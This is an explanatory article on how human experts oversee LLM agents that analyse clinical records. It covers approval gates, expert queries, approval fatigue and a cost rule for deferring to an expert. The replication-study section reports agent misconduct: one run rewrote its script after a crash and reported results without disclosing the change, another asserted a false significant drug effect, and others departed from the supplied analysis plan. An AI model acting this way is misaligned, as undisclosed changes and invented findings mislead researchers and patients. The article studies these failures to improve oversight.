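# Human oversight of LLM agents running clinical data analysis: when the agent should ask the expert, and what interruptions cost

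## What does such an agent do, and where can an expert step in?

An LLM agent for clinical data analysis is software that uses a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out a medical study on existing patient records. The model plans the steps, writes and runs code or database queries, reads the results and continues, without a human prompt at each step. Human oversight means that a person with the relevant knowledge can inform, correct or stop the agent.

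*Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes CARIS, a working system that takes a topic in plain language and produces a research plan, an application to the ethics board, a dataset, trained prediction models and a draft manuscript. In three test studies, the planning and paperwork took about two to two and a half hours, the modelling five minutes to ten hours, and the manuscript five to ten minutes. In *LLM-Based Data Science Agents*, a survey of 45 agents for data analysis in general, Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025) found that over 90 percent lacked explicit mechanisms for trust and safety.

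### One study, five stages

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) divides a clinical analysis into five stages: research question, analysis plan, cohort selection, statistical model and written results. In an invented study that follows these stages, a cardiologist asks an agent whether patients admitted with heart failure stay out of hospital longer if they start a certain drug before going home. The agent has ten years of records from one hospital.

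First the agent has to turn the cardiologist's sentence into a question with a definite population, treatment, comparison and outcome. "Out of hospital" is ambiguous, because a return could mean any unplanned admission, including one for a broken hip, or only an admission for heart failure. The records hold both kinds, and the agent can't find out by querying them which one the cardiologist cares about. Experts who worked with CARIS addressed points like this in some of their 19 revisions to the ethics documents across the three studies. The revisions about study design mostly tightened outcome definitions and entry rules.

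The next step is the statistical analysis plan (SAP), which sets out the cohort (the patients who meet the study's entry rules), outcomes, variables and models before the analysis begins. Much of the plan concerns covariates, which are patient characteristics, such as age, included in the model alongside the treatment so that it compares otherwise similar patients. If doctors give the drug mainly to younger people, who would return to hospital less often anyway, including age corrects for that. Kidney function on the day of discharge is harder to decide on. It belongs in the model if it reflects how ill the patient was on arrival, but if the drug has already changed it, adjusting for it removes part of the drug's effect. The recorded values are the same in both cases, so the decision depends on a judgment about cause and effect that comes from outside the dataset.

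Then the agent queries the hospital's electronic health record for the cohort, and it needs a rule for who "started" the drug. A doctor may have ordered it on Monday, and a nurse may have withheld it all week because of low blood pressure. The record stores orders and administrations in separate tables. *VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent at the Mayo Clinic, gives this distinction as an example of where a query can run successfully on the wrong source. That would be a silent error, a mistake that causes no crash or warning and produces a plausible result.

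A table of drugs given can be as inaccurate as a table of drugs ordered. In *Assessment of Electronic Clinical Monitoring Systems in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit*, Pham, Tachinardi and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of table with what the infusion pumps were actually delivering to 27 ventilated children. Each table matched the pumps 31 percent of the time, on average per patient. In the administration table, 88 percent of the errors concerned whether a drug was running at all, while nearly half of the errors in the order table were wrong doses. These were continuous infusions in a single children's unit, and records of tablets on a heart ward may well be more accurate, so someone has to know how reliable the tables are for the drugs and ward being studied.

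The cohort also needs an exact boundary between included and excluded patients. Heart failure studies often use the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. "Below 40 percent" and "40 percent or below" select different patients whenever doctors have recorded a value of exactly 40 percent. In the eye-disease data that Wu and colleagues used, whether the cutoff value itself was included changed which side of the boundary 184 of 5,978 eyes fell on.

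Human experts disagree about such rules too. In *Reproducible variability*, Ostropolets, Albogami and colleagues (2023) gave nine expert teams the same written description of a published cohort, the clinical codes and the tools, so the teams had to work out only the logic. On average, a team agreed fully with the original on four of ten entry criteria. The original cohort had 6,196 patients, while the teams' versions ranged from 2,159 to 63,619. An agent that reads the same kind of text faces the same gaps, and a better model would not fill them because the information isn't in the text.

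In *M4Bench*, a set of 28 test tasks on intensive care records, Ill, Al Attrach and colleagues (2026) point out that the schema (the database's list of tables and fields) doesn't define many clinical variables. Their definitions depend on time windows, item codes and rules for missing values. For example, someone computing SOFA, a standard score of organ failure, must decide whether an organ with no measurement counts as healthy. When the researchers gave agents written rules that clinicians had reviewed, agreement with the reference results rose by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1.

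### The model and its numbers

The fourth stage is the statistical model. In the heart failure study, some patients return after a week, some after a year, and others have not returned when the records end. Statisticians call the last group censored, because their time to readmission is known only to be longer than the time covered by their records. *CleanSurvival* (2026), a paper on preparing such data, explains that dropping these patients shrinks the sample or biases the result. Survival analysis methods keep them in, counting each patient as event-free for as long as the records show it. The name comes from studies of death, but the event can be anything with a date, such as readmission.

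It usually produces a hazard ratio, which compares the hazard in two groups. The hazard is the rate at which an event occurs at a given moment among those who have not yet had it. A hazard ratio of 0.80 for the drug would mean that at any point in follow-up, treated patients return at 80 percent of the rate of untreated ones. The common Cox model assumes that this ratio stays constant over time. For a covariate measured on a scale, the ratio depends on the unit. In the published study that Wu and colleagues took as their reference, eyes that started with five more letters of vision on the test chart reached a good-vision target at 1.434 times the rate. Per single letter, the same relationship is about 1.075 (1.075 to the fifth power is roughly 1.44), so a reader who misses the unit could mistake a strong predictor for a weak one.

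Concordance measures how well the model ranks patients by risk. It is the share of comparable pairs in which the patient with the higher predicted risk had the event first, with tied predictions counting half. *A comprehensive simulation study evaluating the predictive performance* of survival models writes the underlying probability as P(rᵢ > rⱼ | tᵢ < tⱼ), where r is predicted risk and t is time to the event. Suppose Ann returns on day 20, Bashir returns on day 90, and Chen's records end on day 60 with no return. Ann forms a comparable pair with each of the others, but Bashir and Chen don't form one because Chen might have returned on day 61 or never. If the model ranks Ann above Chen but below Bashir, it gets one of the two pairs right and has a concordance of 0.5, which is no better than guessing. A perfect ranking scores 1. The model in the reference eye study scored 0.749, which means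 it ranked about three in four comparable pairs correctly.

At this stage, the agent also chooses how to handle patients who die at home before any readmission. It can treat a death as the end of follow-up, like a record that stops, or as a competing event that rules out readmission. The two approaches estimate different quantities, and a drug that kills patients quickly could appear to prevent readmission if nobody considers how deaths are handled.

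Finally, the agent writes up the results. Suppose the hazard ratio is 0.93. The agent could write that the drug "reduces" readmissions, which only a randomised trial would comfortably support, or that patients who took the drug had fewer readmissions. It could also call the difference worthwhile or negligible. That choice depends on how many days at home justify a new tablet with side effects, which is a medical judgement that the dataset doesn't contain.

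### Three kinds of expert

These choices belong to different people, so "ask the expert" is incomplete advice unless it says which expert. A clinician can judge medical meaning: which readmissions matter, whether a missing measurement probably means the organ is healthy, and whether the direction of a result is biologically implausible. A biostatistician can judge method, such as how the model should treat kidney function and deaths, and whether the code fits the model that the SAP describes. A data analyst who knows the hospital's records can judge whether a table holds what its name suggests, how to link a patient's visits, and which of several timestamps marks the real event. The analyst's part is easy to underrate, given that the base component of the Mayo Clinic's record system alone has more than 150 tables and 2,000 documented fields, according to Li and colleagues.

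Some questions need two of these experts. For the "ordered or given" question, the clinician can say that only a swallowed tablet affects the heart, and the analyst can say whether the administration table is reliable on that ward. With only one of these answers, the agent could use the wrong table. One person may hold two of these roles, and often does in small research groups. Experts are also limited by what they can access. CARIS users see processed outputs but never the patient files, so a clinician using it could question an odd count but could not open the records to find the cause.

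### Four ways for a human to come in

The designs for involving these experts differ in who starts the contact, whether the run waits and what the human gets to look at.

| Design | Who starts the contact | Does the run wait? | What the human sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert query | The agent, at a moment it picks itself | It can stop, or carry on with other work or a provisional answer | A specific question, perhaps with the options |
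| Approval gate | The workflow, at a point the team fixed in advance | Yes, until a human approves, edits or rejects | An intermediate artifact, such as the cohort rules with patient counts |
| End-of-run validation | The team, after the run | The run is over; use of the results waits | The finished tables, code and text |
| Unprompted intervention | The human, at any time | Only if the human stops it | Whatever log or partial output the system shows |

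An intermediate artifact is a short, readable statement of an analytic choice, written so that a human can inspect and change it during the run. End-of-run validation can include both automatic and human checks. In an expert query, the agent either gets information from the expert and then decides, or hands the decision to the expert, which is called deferral.

The scheme borrows from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which sorts agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The human answering an expert query corresponds loosely to the consultant, and the human at an approval gate to the approver. However, the paper's approver hears from the agent mainly when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, whereas an approval gate comes at the same point in every run. The paper's observer can read the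 logs and switch the agent off but cannot redirect its work, which unprompted intervention usually allows.

Real systems mix the designs. The Mayo Clinic agent has a gate between cohort and outcome analysis. Investigators check the selected sources, the definitions and the number of patients each rule removes, then confirm the cohort before the survival curves appear. CARIS asks the user questions while it drafts the plan. Because it does this in every study, the step falls somewhere between an expert query and a gate.

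The available figures on unprompted intervention come from software work, not clinical analysis. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in 2026 on Anthropic's usage data for its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. Programmers can do that partly because broken code tends to fail visibly, unlike a cohort built on the wrong drug table.

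### Too much contact or too little

As a made-up example, suppose a run contains twenty choices like the ones above, and the agent gets each right 95 percent of the time, independently. The chance that all twenty are right is about 36 percent, so leaving the agent alone looks reckless. But an expert who reviews all twenty will find, on average, only one that is wrong, and has to stay alert through nineteen that are fine. Balancing the risk of missed errors against the demands on the expert's attention is the central difficulty in designing oversight.

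By default, Claude Code asks programmers for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that these frequent requests lead over time to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In clinical analysis, each check can also take a long time, and Wu and colleagues describe a "verification time-tax" for auditing an agent's code line by line. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that when the material is too complex for users to follow, they may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided.

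If the agent rarely consults the expert, an error can carry through to the manuscript. For example, if the agent mistakes the order table for the administration table in the third stage, the wrong patients enter the treated group, the hazard ratio compares the wrong groups, and the agent writes a fluent explanation of the difference. Every later step can be correct given its input, so an expert who sees only the manuscript has to work back through all the steps to find one wrong table name.

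### Why the bedside is a poor guide

Much of what researchers know about doctors supervising AI comes from patient care, which differs from data analysis in ways that matter for timing. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervised bedside agent that gathers earlier test results, drafts an order and queues it for a clinician's signature. Signing a wrong order can hurt one identifiable patient within hours. An error in a data analysis reaches patients later, through a published finding that changes prescribing or a prediction model that a hospital installs. Studies of routine records also inform decisions by drug regulators and insurers (*Reproducibility of real-world evidence studies using clinical practice data*, 2022). An analysis error may therefore affect far more people, and none of them is likely to trace the harm to a detail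 such as a table name.

Unlike a treatment already given to a patient, most of an analysis can be redone. An agent can rebuild a cohort overnight, so it is reasonable to let a run continue on a provisional answer while the expert is in clinic. But reruns can introduce new errors. Li and colleagues tested their agent on 192 synthetic runs in which it revised its work after a clarification of one study requirement. The revision turned 19 faulty results into correct ones and 11 correct results into faulty ones. A rerun also can't make the expert forget earlier results. Once the cardiologist has seen that one definition of "started" gives a hazard ratio of 0.80 and the other 0.97, choosing between them is no longer a neutral decision about records, so the agent has to ask an expert that question before it runs the model.

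## Where do the agents go wrong, and who could notice?

Finding an agent's silent errors is much easier when someone already knows the right answer, so Wu and colleagues had an agent redo a finished study. The original, *Insights from survival analyses during 12 years of anti-VEGF therapy* (Fu and colleagues, 2020), covers 7,802 eyes that Moorfields Eye Hospital in London treated with repeated injections for neovascular macular degeneration, a disease in which abnormal blood vessels damage the centre of the retina. Fu's team released the data, which include 118,255 clinic visits, and their script in the statistical programming language R. Fu is also an author of Wu and colleagues' evaluation.

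The study has three outcomes: how long an eye takes to reach 70 letters on the vision chart, how long it stays at that level, and how long it takes to decline to 35 letters or fewer.

The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-tier Anthropic model, used in three modes. Chat is the ordinary conversation window, Code writes and runs scripts on the user's computer, and Cowork has the most freedom, including the choice of programming language. The researchers also gave the agent three levels of guidance. At the lowest level, it received only the data and a data dictionary, and proposed research questions. At the middle level, it received the three outcomes, then wrote and carried out its own statistical analysis plan (SAP). At the highest level, it carried out a detailed SAP that the researchers had drafted from the original paper. The researchers ran each combination of mode and guidance three times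 separately, for a total of 27 runs. Eighteen involved an analysis, and 17 of those finished.

The proposed questions were mostly sensible. Two graders gave them an average of 4.2 out of 5 for importance and 3.0 for novelty. The more original ones, such as those on ethnic disparities, scored 2.0 for feasibility because the dataset lacked the variables needed to answer them.

The runs also agreed closely on their Kaplan-Meier estimates, which give the share of patients who have not yet had the event at each point in time. Every finished run put the median time to 70 letters at 2.03 or 2.04 years, in line with the original's 2.0. The Kaplan-Meier method needs no covariates, so it leaves fewer choices to get wrong. *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models* also reports that model-written code almost exactly reproduced the survival curves of 160 synthetic cancer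 patients.

However, runs can agree with each other and still differ from the original analysis. The runs gave the same median for the time an eye stayed at 70 letters, 0.54 years, but the abstract by Fu and colleagues gives 1.1 years. The two analyses may define the outcome differently, but someone who saw only the matching figures from the runs would have no reason to check.

### The errors, one by one

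All six Chat and Code runs that wrote their own statistical analysis plan analysed 5,794 eyes for the first outcome instead of the reference's 5,978. Each script used a strict inequality where the original allowed equality, which excluded the same 184 eyes, about 3 percent of the cohort. The same loss in a seventh run, in Cowork mode, appears in Wu and colleagues' results table but not in their text.

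Five of the six Chat and Code runs still reported a concordance of 0.749, the same as the reference, and a hazard ratio of 1.075 per letter, equivalent to the published one. The loss barely changed the main results here, so nobody would have found it by comparing them. In a study with many patients exactly at the cutoff, the same error could change the conclusion.

The next error concerns the number of injections, which grows during follow-up. An eye that takes longer to reach the target has time to receive more of them. Treating the final total as if it were known on the first day puts future information into the model. Analysts can avoid this with a counting-process structure, which splits each eye's follow-up into intervals and gives each interval its own row with the injection count at that time. According to the article's text, the SAP supplied to the agent described this structure but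 excluded injection count from the model formula and gave the reason. The agent built the intervals but included injection count anyway.

In four of the eight completed runs with a supplied SAP, the hazard ratio for starting vision was between 1.219 and 1.264 instead of the published 1.434. The ratio applies to every five letters and compounds, so the error grows with the gap in starting vision. An eye that starts 20 letters ahead of another reaches the target at about 4.2 times the rate under the published ratio, and about 2.2 times the rate under the lowest of the four estimates.

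Including injection count can't by itself explain the low estimates. The results table gives the other four runs the same mark for that variable, yet their hazard ratios were between 1.430 and 1.436, almost identical to the reference value. The table's footnote also calls injection count a "required variable" that the agents failed to treat as changing over time, which is hard to reconcile with an SAP that excluded it. The abstract by Fu and colleagues lists injection number as a predictor, with a hazard ratio of 1.123, so perhaps the original study used it in one model and not in another. According to both the text and the table, the agents mishandled the variable, and the main estimate shifted by 12 to 15 percent in half of these runs. Neither establishes that leaving the variable out would have prevented the shift.

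One of the four low estimates came from a Cowork run with other problems. The agent used Python instead of R and cut the follow-up into 83,088 intervals, compared with 35,949 in the reference. Concordance rose from 0.749 to 0.867. The extra intervals probably raised it because concordance compares pairs of patients, and software that treats every interval as a separate patient counts pairs that don't exist. A reader without the reference would see only a model that appears to rank patients unusually well. The run's cohort of 5,809 eyes also differed from the reference cohort, although the article's text says that every completed run with a supplied SAP matched it.

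The same run reversed a finding. The event for the second outcome is losing good vision, so a hazard ratio below 1 for better starting vision would mean that eyes that start with better vision keep good vision longer. The run produced the opposite result, and the agent confidently wrote that better starting vision was "paradoxically" associated with a shorter period of good vision. Wu and colleagues call such misleading text undetectable without expert code review. That seems too pessimistic, because an ophthalmologist could question the direction just from reading the sentence, especially given the word "paradoxically". Someone would still need to read the code to find the cause.

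A different false finding would be harder for a clinician to catch. Another Cowork run reported that aflibercept, one of the injected drugs, was significantly better at getting eyes to 70 letters. The original study found no such effect, but it is plausible that one drug works better than another, so a clinician would have little medical reason to doubt the claim. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the agent invented the significance or overinterpreted its output.

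In one Chat run, the SAP correctly treated vision as a continuous scale, but the script divided it into categories and crashed. The agent fixed the problem, reran the analysis and wrote up the results without mentioning the change. Anyone who archived the first script with those results would have code that could not have produced them.

Some errors were omissions. In the original runs, the agents never tested the Cox model's assumption of a constant hazard ratio. The researchers later tested it and found that several important variables violated it. They also found that the original R code ignored the link between records from the same patient. An agent could therefore match the reference and share its flaws. When the researchers asked for diagnostic tests, the agents ran them in 17 of 18 runs, so they had skipped them mainly because nobody had asked.

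### Why good plans did not predict good code

The agent chose suitable statistical methods in all nine SAPs it wrote itself, and proposed a way to handle competing risks in each. Yet the two best plans led to the worst analyses. The most precise one, from Chat, preceded the crash. The most detailed one, from Cowork, excluded injection count, but the code included it and produced a hazard ratio of 1.329. The least specific plan led to the right cohort and a hazard ratio of 1.427.

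With only nine plans, this pattern could be chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that language models produce prose and code through functionally distinct processes, or that the plan no longer fit in the model's context window. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Another, simpler reason to expect a gap is that a plan can leave a boundary open and still look complete to a reviewer, but the agent has to settle it when writing the code. The agents also reproduced what a plan included more reliably than what it deliberately left out, and a correct exclusion leaves nothing in the code for a reviewer to find. A biostatistician who approves the SAP therefore knows little about the formula that the agent will run.

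A more explicit plan did help with the cohort. Seven of the eight completed runs with a supplied SAP analysed exactly 5,978 eyes.

### Why repeating the run did not expose the error

Repeating an analysis exposes random mistakes well. If an agent has a one-in-five chance of making a certain mistake in each run, independently of the other runs, the chance that it makes the mistake in all six runs is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 16,000. Six identical results would therefore be reassuring.

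The six Chat and Code runs were not independent in this sense, because they used the same model, which tended to write a strict inequality when the instructions left the boundary unclear. If the model has such a default, the sixth run adds almost no information to the first. A majority vote among all nine runs at this level would have chosen the wrong cohort by seven to two. The two Cowork runs that differed would have been more useful than the vote, because they showed that the boundary was open to interpretation.

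When the researchers questioned Sonnet 4.6 in fresh sessions without any files, it correctly recalled the published cohort size of 5,978 and the hazard ratio of 1.43. In the analyses, however, it reported 5,794 eyes and, in one run, a hazard ratio of 1.329. Wu and colleagues take this difference as evidence that the agent ran the analysis instead of reciting the paper. It also means that no step in the runs compared the new results with what the model could recall about the study.

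### How far these results reach

This was a pilot study with one dataset, which its owners had already cleaned. An agent working on raw hospital tables would have more opportunities to go wrong. Sonnet 4.6 was a mid-tier model, and Anthropic has since released Sonnet 5. Three runs per combination are enough to show that an error can happen and recur, but too few to estimate reliably how often it happens. The modes also differed in their tools and computing environments, so autonomy alone may not explain the differences between their results.

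The reviewers probably missed some errors that left the numbers unchanged, because they examined a run's code only when its numbers differed from the reference. Errors were also hard to detect from the written summaries. The reviewers rated eight of the 17 summaries satisfactory on all three criteria, but three of those eight came from runs that had lost the 184 eyes.

### Do newer models still make silent errors?

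*ClinLens* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 126 tasks using records from a single health system. The tasks combine tables with doctors' notes, ECGs, chest X-rays and heart ultrasound scans. In one type of task, the agent must test whether adding other kinds of data to a patient's tabular records from the first 24 hours in hospital improves predictions of later deterioration.

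The benchmark has three scores. Execution success, the highest, is easy to misread because it means only that the run finished and the system accepted its submission, whether or not the answer was right. Final-answer accuracy is the share of answers that matched the reference. A strict pass requires a matching answer and valid supporting work, including the right patients, rows and intermediate files.

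The best performer was OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol running in Codex, the company's programming agent. It scored 86.4 percent for execution, 54.0 percent for final answers and 29.4 percent for strict passes. It got 68 answers right, but only 37 of those through valid work. With another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, Codex completed every task but got 15.0 percent of the answers right, so a finished run is very weak evidence of a correct analysis.

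Zhu and colleagues examined the failures more closely by pooling ten set-ups that used GPT-5.6-Luna or Google's Gemini-3.7-Flash. The most common first failure was connecting records to the wrong episode, such as the wrong hospital admission or intensive care stay. Of 1,010 runs on tasks other than prediction, 899 passed the checks on patient identity, but only 59 of these also passed the checks on episodes. Some agents attached the same chest X-ray to several admissions. Others compared two heart scans that were not consecutive, although the task specified how to choose them.

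Even so, the agents sometimes got the right answer. In one type of task, 55 of 60 answers matched the reference, though none of those 55 came from the correct set of episodes. The agents may have been lucky, or perhaps this mistake couldn't change the answer. Either way, an expert who checked only the answer would have approved all 55.

The researchers deliberately favoured difficult tasks, so these scores don't show how well agents handle ordinary clinical analyses. They also ran most tasks only once and had no human data scientists for comparison. In 16 of the 20 task types, none of the ten set-ups produced a correct answer, which may partly reflect strict matching rules.

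*ASCENT* (Ziletti, D'Ambrosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in use at the drug company Bayer and a test in which every question contains one known trap. One question, for example, asks how many patients had blood glucose above 250 mg/dL, when the database stores glucose in mixed units. In the version with 156 questions on American hospital records, agents using Sonnet 5 avoided the trap 75 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a fixed sequence of steps that never revised its query. Other language models graded the answers, and an answer that avoided the trap could still be wrong for another reason. Telling the agent to critique its own work raised Sonnet 5's score from 75 to 83 percent in one set-up, but such instructions had no consistent benefit across the others.

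Bayer's experience in real projects is more informative about who might notice mistakes. Between July and September 2026, 36 people used the system. The mistakes that mattered were silent, such as counting billing records instead of hospital stays. Users often became suspicious when they saw an implausible zero, a near-perfect match or a total that clashed with clinical expectations. A clinician who knows roughly how many heart failure patients a hospital admits can make that kind of check without reading code.

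A reader's expectations don't always reveal an error. In *Agentic coding without the cloud*, Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026) had agents prepare data from a long-running British survey, not from hospital records. One small model coded a set of missing incomes as 1 instead of −1, so they no longer looked missing, and the script ran without warnings. In the resulting data, people in paid work at 19 earned £10.60 more at 32 than everyone else, whereas in the correct data they earned £38.64 less. A reader could easily explain either result, since early workers gain experience but may miss out on university. Nixon and colleagues found the error only by comparing the dataset with the correct one cell by cell. The strongest model they tested reproduced all six reference estimates, so a better model can avoid some of these errors.

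### Who could see each error?

Experts can only notice errors in what they can see. A clinician with a readable list of the rules for who enters the study could question a cutoff that the finished manuscript doesn't show. *ProCARE* (2026), a paper on automating studies of routine patient data, notes that code must preserve both what one row represents (the "analysis grain") and the times that anchor each patient's record. A data analyst is usually best placed to check both.

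*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) found that two kinds of automatic check, fixed rules and language-model judges, detect different errors. It studied agents that act in patient care, not agents that analyze data.

Wu and colleagues didn't test which expert would catch which error. The table below is therefore an inference from how each error arose, and it assumes that the experts see the relevant material and examine it carefully. The last column is for someone who has the finished text and tables but not the code or data.

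| Error | Clinician | Biostatistician | Data analyst | Automatic check | Reader of the results alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cohort boundary | Yes, if the rule appears in plain words | Yes, by comparing the code with the SAP | Yes, by counting patients exactly at the cutoff | Yes, if the SAP states the boundary | No |
| Variable in the model despite the SAP | Unlikely | Yes, in the model formula | Unlikely | Yes, by comparing the two lists of variables | Only with the SAP and a full list of the model's variables |
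| Over-split intervals and inflated concordance | No | Yes, from the row count | Yes, from the number of rows per patient | Yes, if it knows the expected row count | No, the model just looks better |
| Reversed hazard ratio | Yes, if the direction is implausible | Yes, and can trace the cause | Unlikely | Only if someone has recorded the expected direction | Yes, with clinical knowledge |
| False claim that one drug is better | Unlikely, because it sounds plausible | Yes, by checking the model and its output | Unlikely | Partly, by comparing the text with the output | No |
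| Results from a different script | No | Yes, by rerunning the script | Yes, by rerunning the script | Yes, by rerunning the script | No |
| Untested model assumption | No | Yes | No | Yes, if the SAP requires the test | Only a reader who knows which test is missing |
| Records linked to the wrong admission | Sometimes, by opening individual records | Unlikely | Yes, by checking the links | Duplicates yes, other wrong links less reliably | No |
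| Missing value treated as a real one | Unlikely | Sometimes, from an odd distribution | Yes, from the data dictionary | Yes, if it has the list of missing-value codes | No |
| Bills counted as hospital stays | Yes, if the total is implausible | Sometimes | Yes, by checking what one row represents | Only with a known total for comparison | Only if the total is implausible |

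## When is a question worth the expert's time?

An expert's answer improves an analysis only when the agent would have got something wrong and the expert puts it right. Suppose the agent in the heart failure study has decided that the hospital's administration table, and not its order table, shows who started the drug. It could check this with the data analyst before going on. Five quantities determine whether it should:

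- *p* is the chance that the agent's choice is wrong.
- *L* is the loss if a wrong choice stands, in hours of work or some other unit.
- *r* is the chance that the expert corrects a wrong choice.
- *h* is the chance that the expert spoils a right one, for instance by misreading the question.
- *c* is the cost of asking, in the same unit as L.

If the agent goes ahead without asking, its expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the analysis can still end up wrong in two ways. The choice may be wrong and the analyst may miss it, which has probability p(1 − r). Or the choice may be right and the analyst may talk the agent out of it, which has probability (1 − p)h. The expected loss is then L × [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)h], plus c for the question itself. Asking is better when this total is below p × L, which simplifies to:

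L × (p·r − (1 − p)·h) > c

The term in brackets is the chance that asking the expert corrects a mistake minus the chance that it introduces one. The rule assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Let L be 20 hours, the time needed to rebuild the cohort and rerun everything that depends on it. Let c be half an hour, the time the analyst needs to read the question, look up the answer and get back to other work. Let h be 0.02. Solving the rule for p gives a threshold of (c/L + h) / (r + h).

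With a careful analyst who corrects 80 percent of wrong choices, the agent should ask when its chance of being wrong is above about 5.5 percent (0.045 / 0.82). With a distracted analyst who corrects 30 percent, the threshold is about 14 percent (0.045 / 0.32). When the agent has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, asking the careful analyst a half-hour question saves an expected 1.24 hours, while asking the distracted one saves about a quarter of an hour, which is less time than the question takes.

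Asking is therefore less worthwhile when the expert is inattentive, even though the agent is as likely to be wrong as before. If the agent chooses without asking, the expected loss is still two hours, so the team needs another way to reduce it, such as an automatic check or a less busy analyst.

The threshold also depends heavily on what is at stake:

| Loss if the error stands | Ask above this p if r = 0.8 | Ask above this p if r = 0.3 |
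|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 33% | 84% |
| 20 hours | 5.5% | 14% |
| 200 hours | 2.7% | 7% |

As the loss grows, the thresholds stop falling because of h, the chance that the expert changes a right choice to a wrong one. Even if questions took none of the expert's time, the agent should not ask when p is below h / (r + h), which is 2.4 percent for the careful analyst and about 6 percent for the distracted one. Below that level, the expert is more likely to introduce an error than to correct one.

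If the agent has a 5 percent chance of error (p) on each of the twenty choices in the made-up run, none reaches the careful analyst's threshold. Under the rule, the agent should then ask nothing and accept an expected loss of 20 hours. Now suppose p still averages 5 percent, but the agent can distinguish sixteen choices with p = 1 percent from four with p = 21 percent. Asking about those four saves about 12 hours and takes two. Most of the benefit of asking comes from identifying the doubtful choices, and whether agents can do this is an empirical question.

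### From rejecting a case to deferring to an expert

The oldest version of the rule comes from pattern recognition, where a machine sorts inputs into classes. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best way for such a machine to "reject", or decline to classify, doubtful inputs. It should reject an input when the expected loss from answering exceeds the fixed cost of a rejection. This is the rule above with r = 1 and h = 0. With the invented costs, the machine would answer only when it was at least 97.5 percent confident. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the cost can vary from case to case, as it would if one question needed an analyst at a desk and another a surgeon between operations.

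Chow's rule requires a misleading finding and an analyst's time to be measured in the same unit, and a hospital may not know how to convert one into the other. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) point out this difficulty in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* and analyse two alternatives. A team can set the highest acceptable error rate for the cases the machine handles alone, then reject as few cases as possible. Or it can set the share of cases the machine must handle alone, then minimise the error rate among them. Franc and colleagues proved that both alternatives lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's rule, which is to reject the cases whose expected loss is above some threshold.

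For an analysis agent, the second alternative amounts to a consultation budget. In the run of twenty choices, a budget of four questions selects the same four doubtful choices as the half-hour threshold did. The agent has to rank choices by expected loss, not by doubt alone. It should ask about a 3 percent chance of a 100-hour mistake (an expected loss of three hours) before a 20 percent chance of a five-hour mistake (one hour).

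In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) described a program that chooses between acting, asking the user, and doing nothing. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's incoming email and could open the calendar and draft an appointment. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. Each option had one value if the user wanted it and another if not, and the program picked the option with the highest expected value.

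The same calculation works for an agent that is unsure whether the cardiologist would want a separate analysis of patients with kidney disease. Suppose, with invented values from 0 to 1, that running the analysis is worth 1 if she wants it and 0 if she doesn't. Skipping it is worth 0.2 if she wants it and 1 if she doesn't, and asking her is worth 0.8 if she wants it and 0.7 if she doesn't. If q is the probability that she wants the analysis, the expected value is q for running it, 1 − 0.8q for skipping it, and 0.7 + 0.1q for asking. The agent should therefore skip the analysis if q is below 33 percent, run it if q is above 78 percent, and ask in between.

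Horvitz also let these values change with the user's situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, so the system needs a higher probability that the user wants the action before taking it. LookOut used a message's length to estimate how long the user would want to read before being offered help, and it withdrew its question if the user didn't answer. When it could not identify a meeting time, it showed the likely week instead of guessing an hour. Similarly, when the expert is busy, an analysis agent can complete the parts of the cohort that don't depend on the open question.

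Neither approach accounts for how accurate the expert is. Research on learning to defer does. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that the most accurate policy hands over a case whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. Both probabilities are for the particular case, so the expert's average accuracy isn't enough to decide. The expert may also have information that isn't in the model's input. A team can add a penalty for each handover, and the expert's advantage then has to exceed that penalty.

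This is the same rule in different terms. The agent is wrong and the expert is right with probability p·r, and both are right with probability (1 − p)(1 − h). The sum is the expert's overall chance of being right. Subtracting the agent's chance, 1 − p, leaves p·r − (1 − p)·h.

Mozannar and Sontag trained the model and the deferral rule together, so that the model could concentrate on cases the expert handled badly. In their toy example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups. A simple model trained on everyone fits neither group well, but if the expert takes the larger group, the model can fit the smaller one well. A hospital that uses a commercial LLM usually can't retrain it this way. The method also needs a record of the expert's past decisions to estimate where the expert is strong, and few teams have recorded many of an analyst's answers about table names.

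### Asking for help without handing over the decision

An agent may ask an expert for information and then make the decision itself. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*. They defined the value of support as the probability that help would materially improve the agent's output, and proved that the best policy is to ask when this value is above a threshold. A question is wasted if the agent is very unsure about something the expert doesn't know either. An agent can also be confident and wrong, as in their example of a diagnostic agent that classifies a patient with Alzheimer's disease as healthy and so doesn't consult a clinician.

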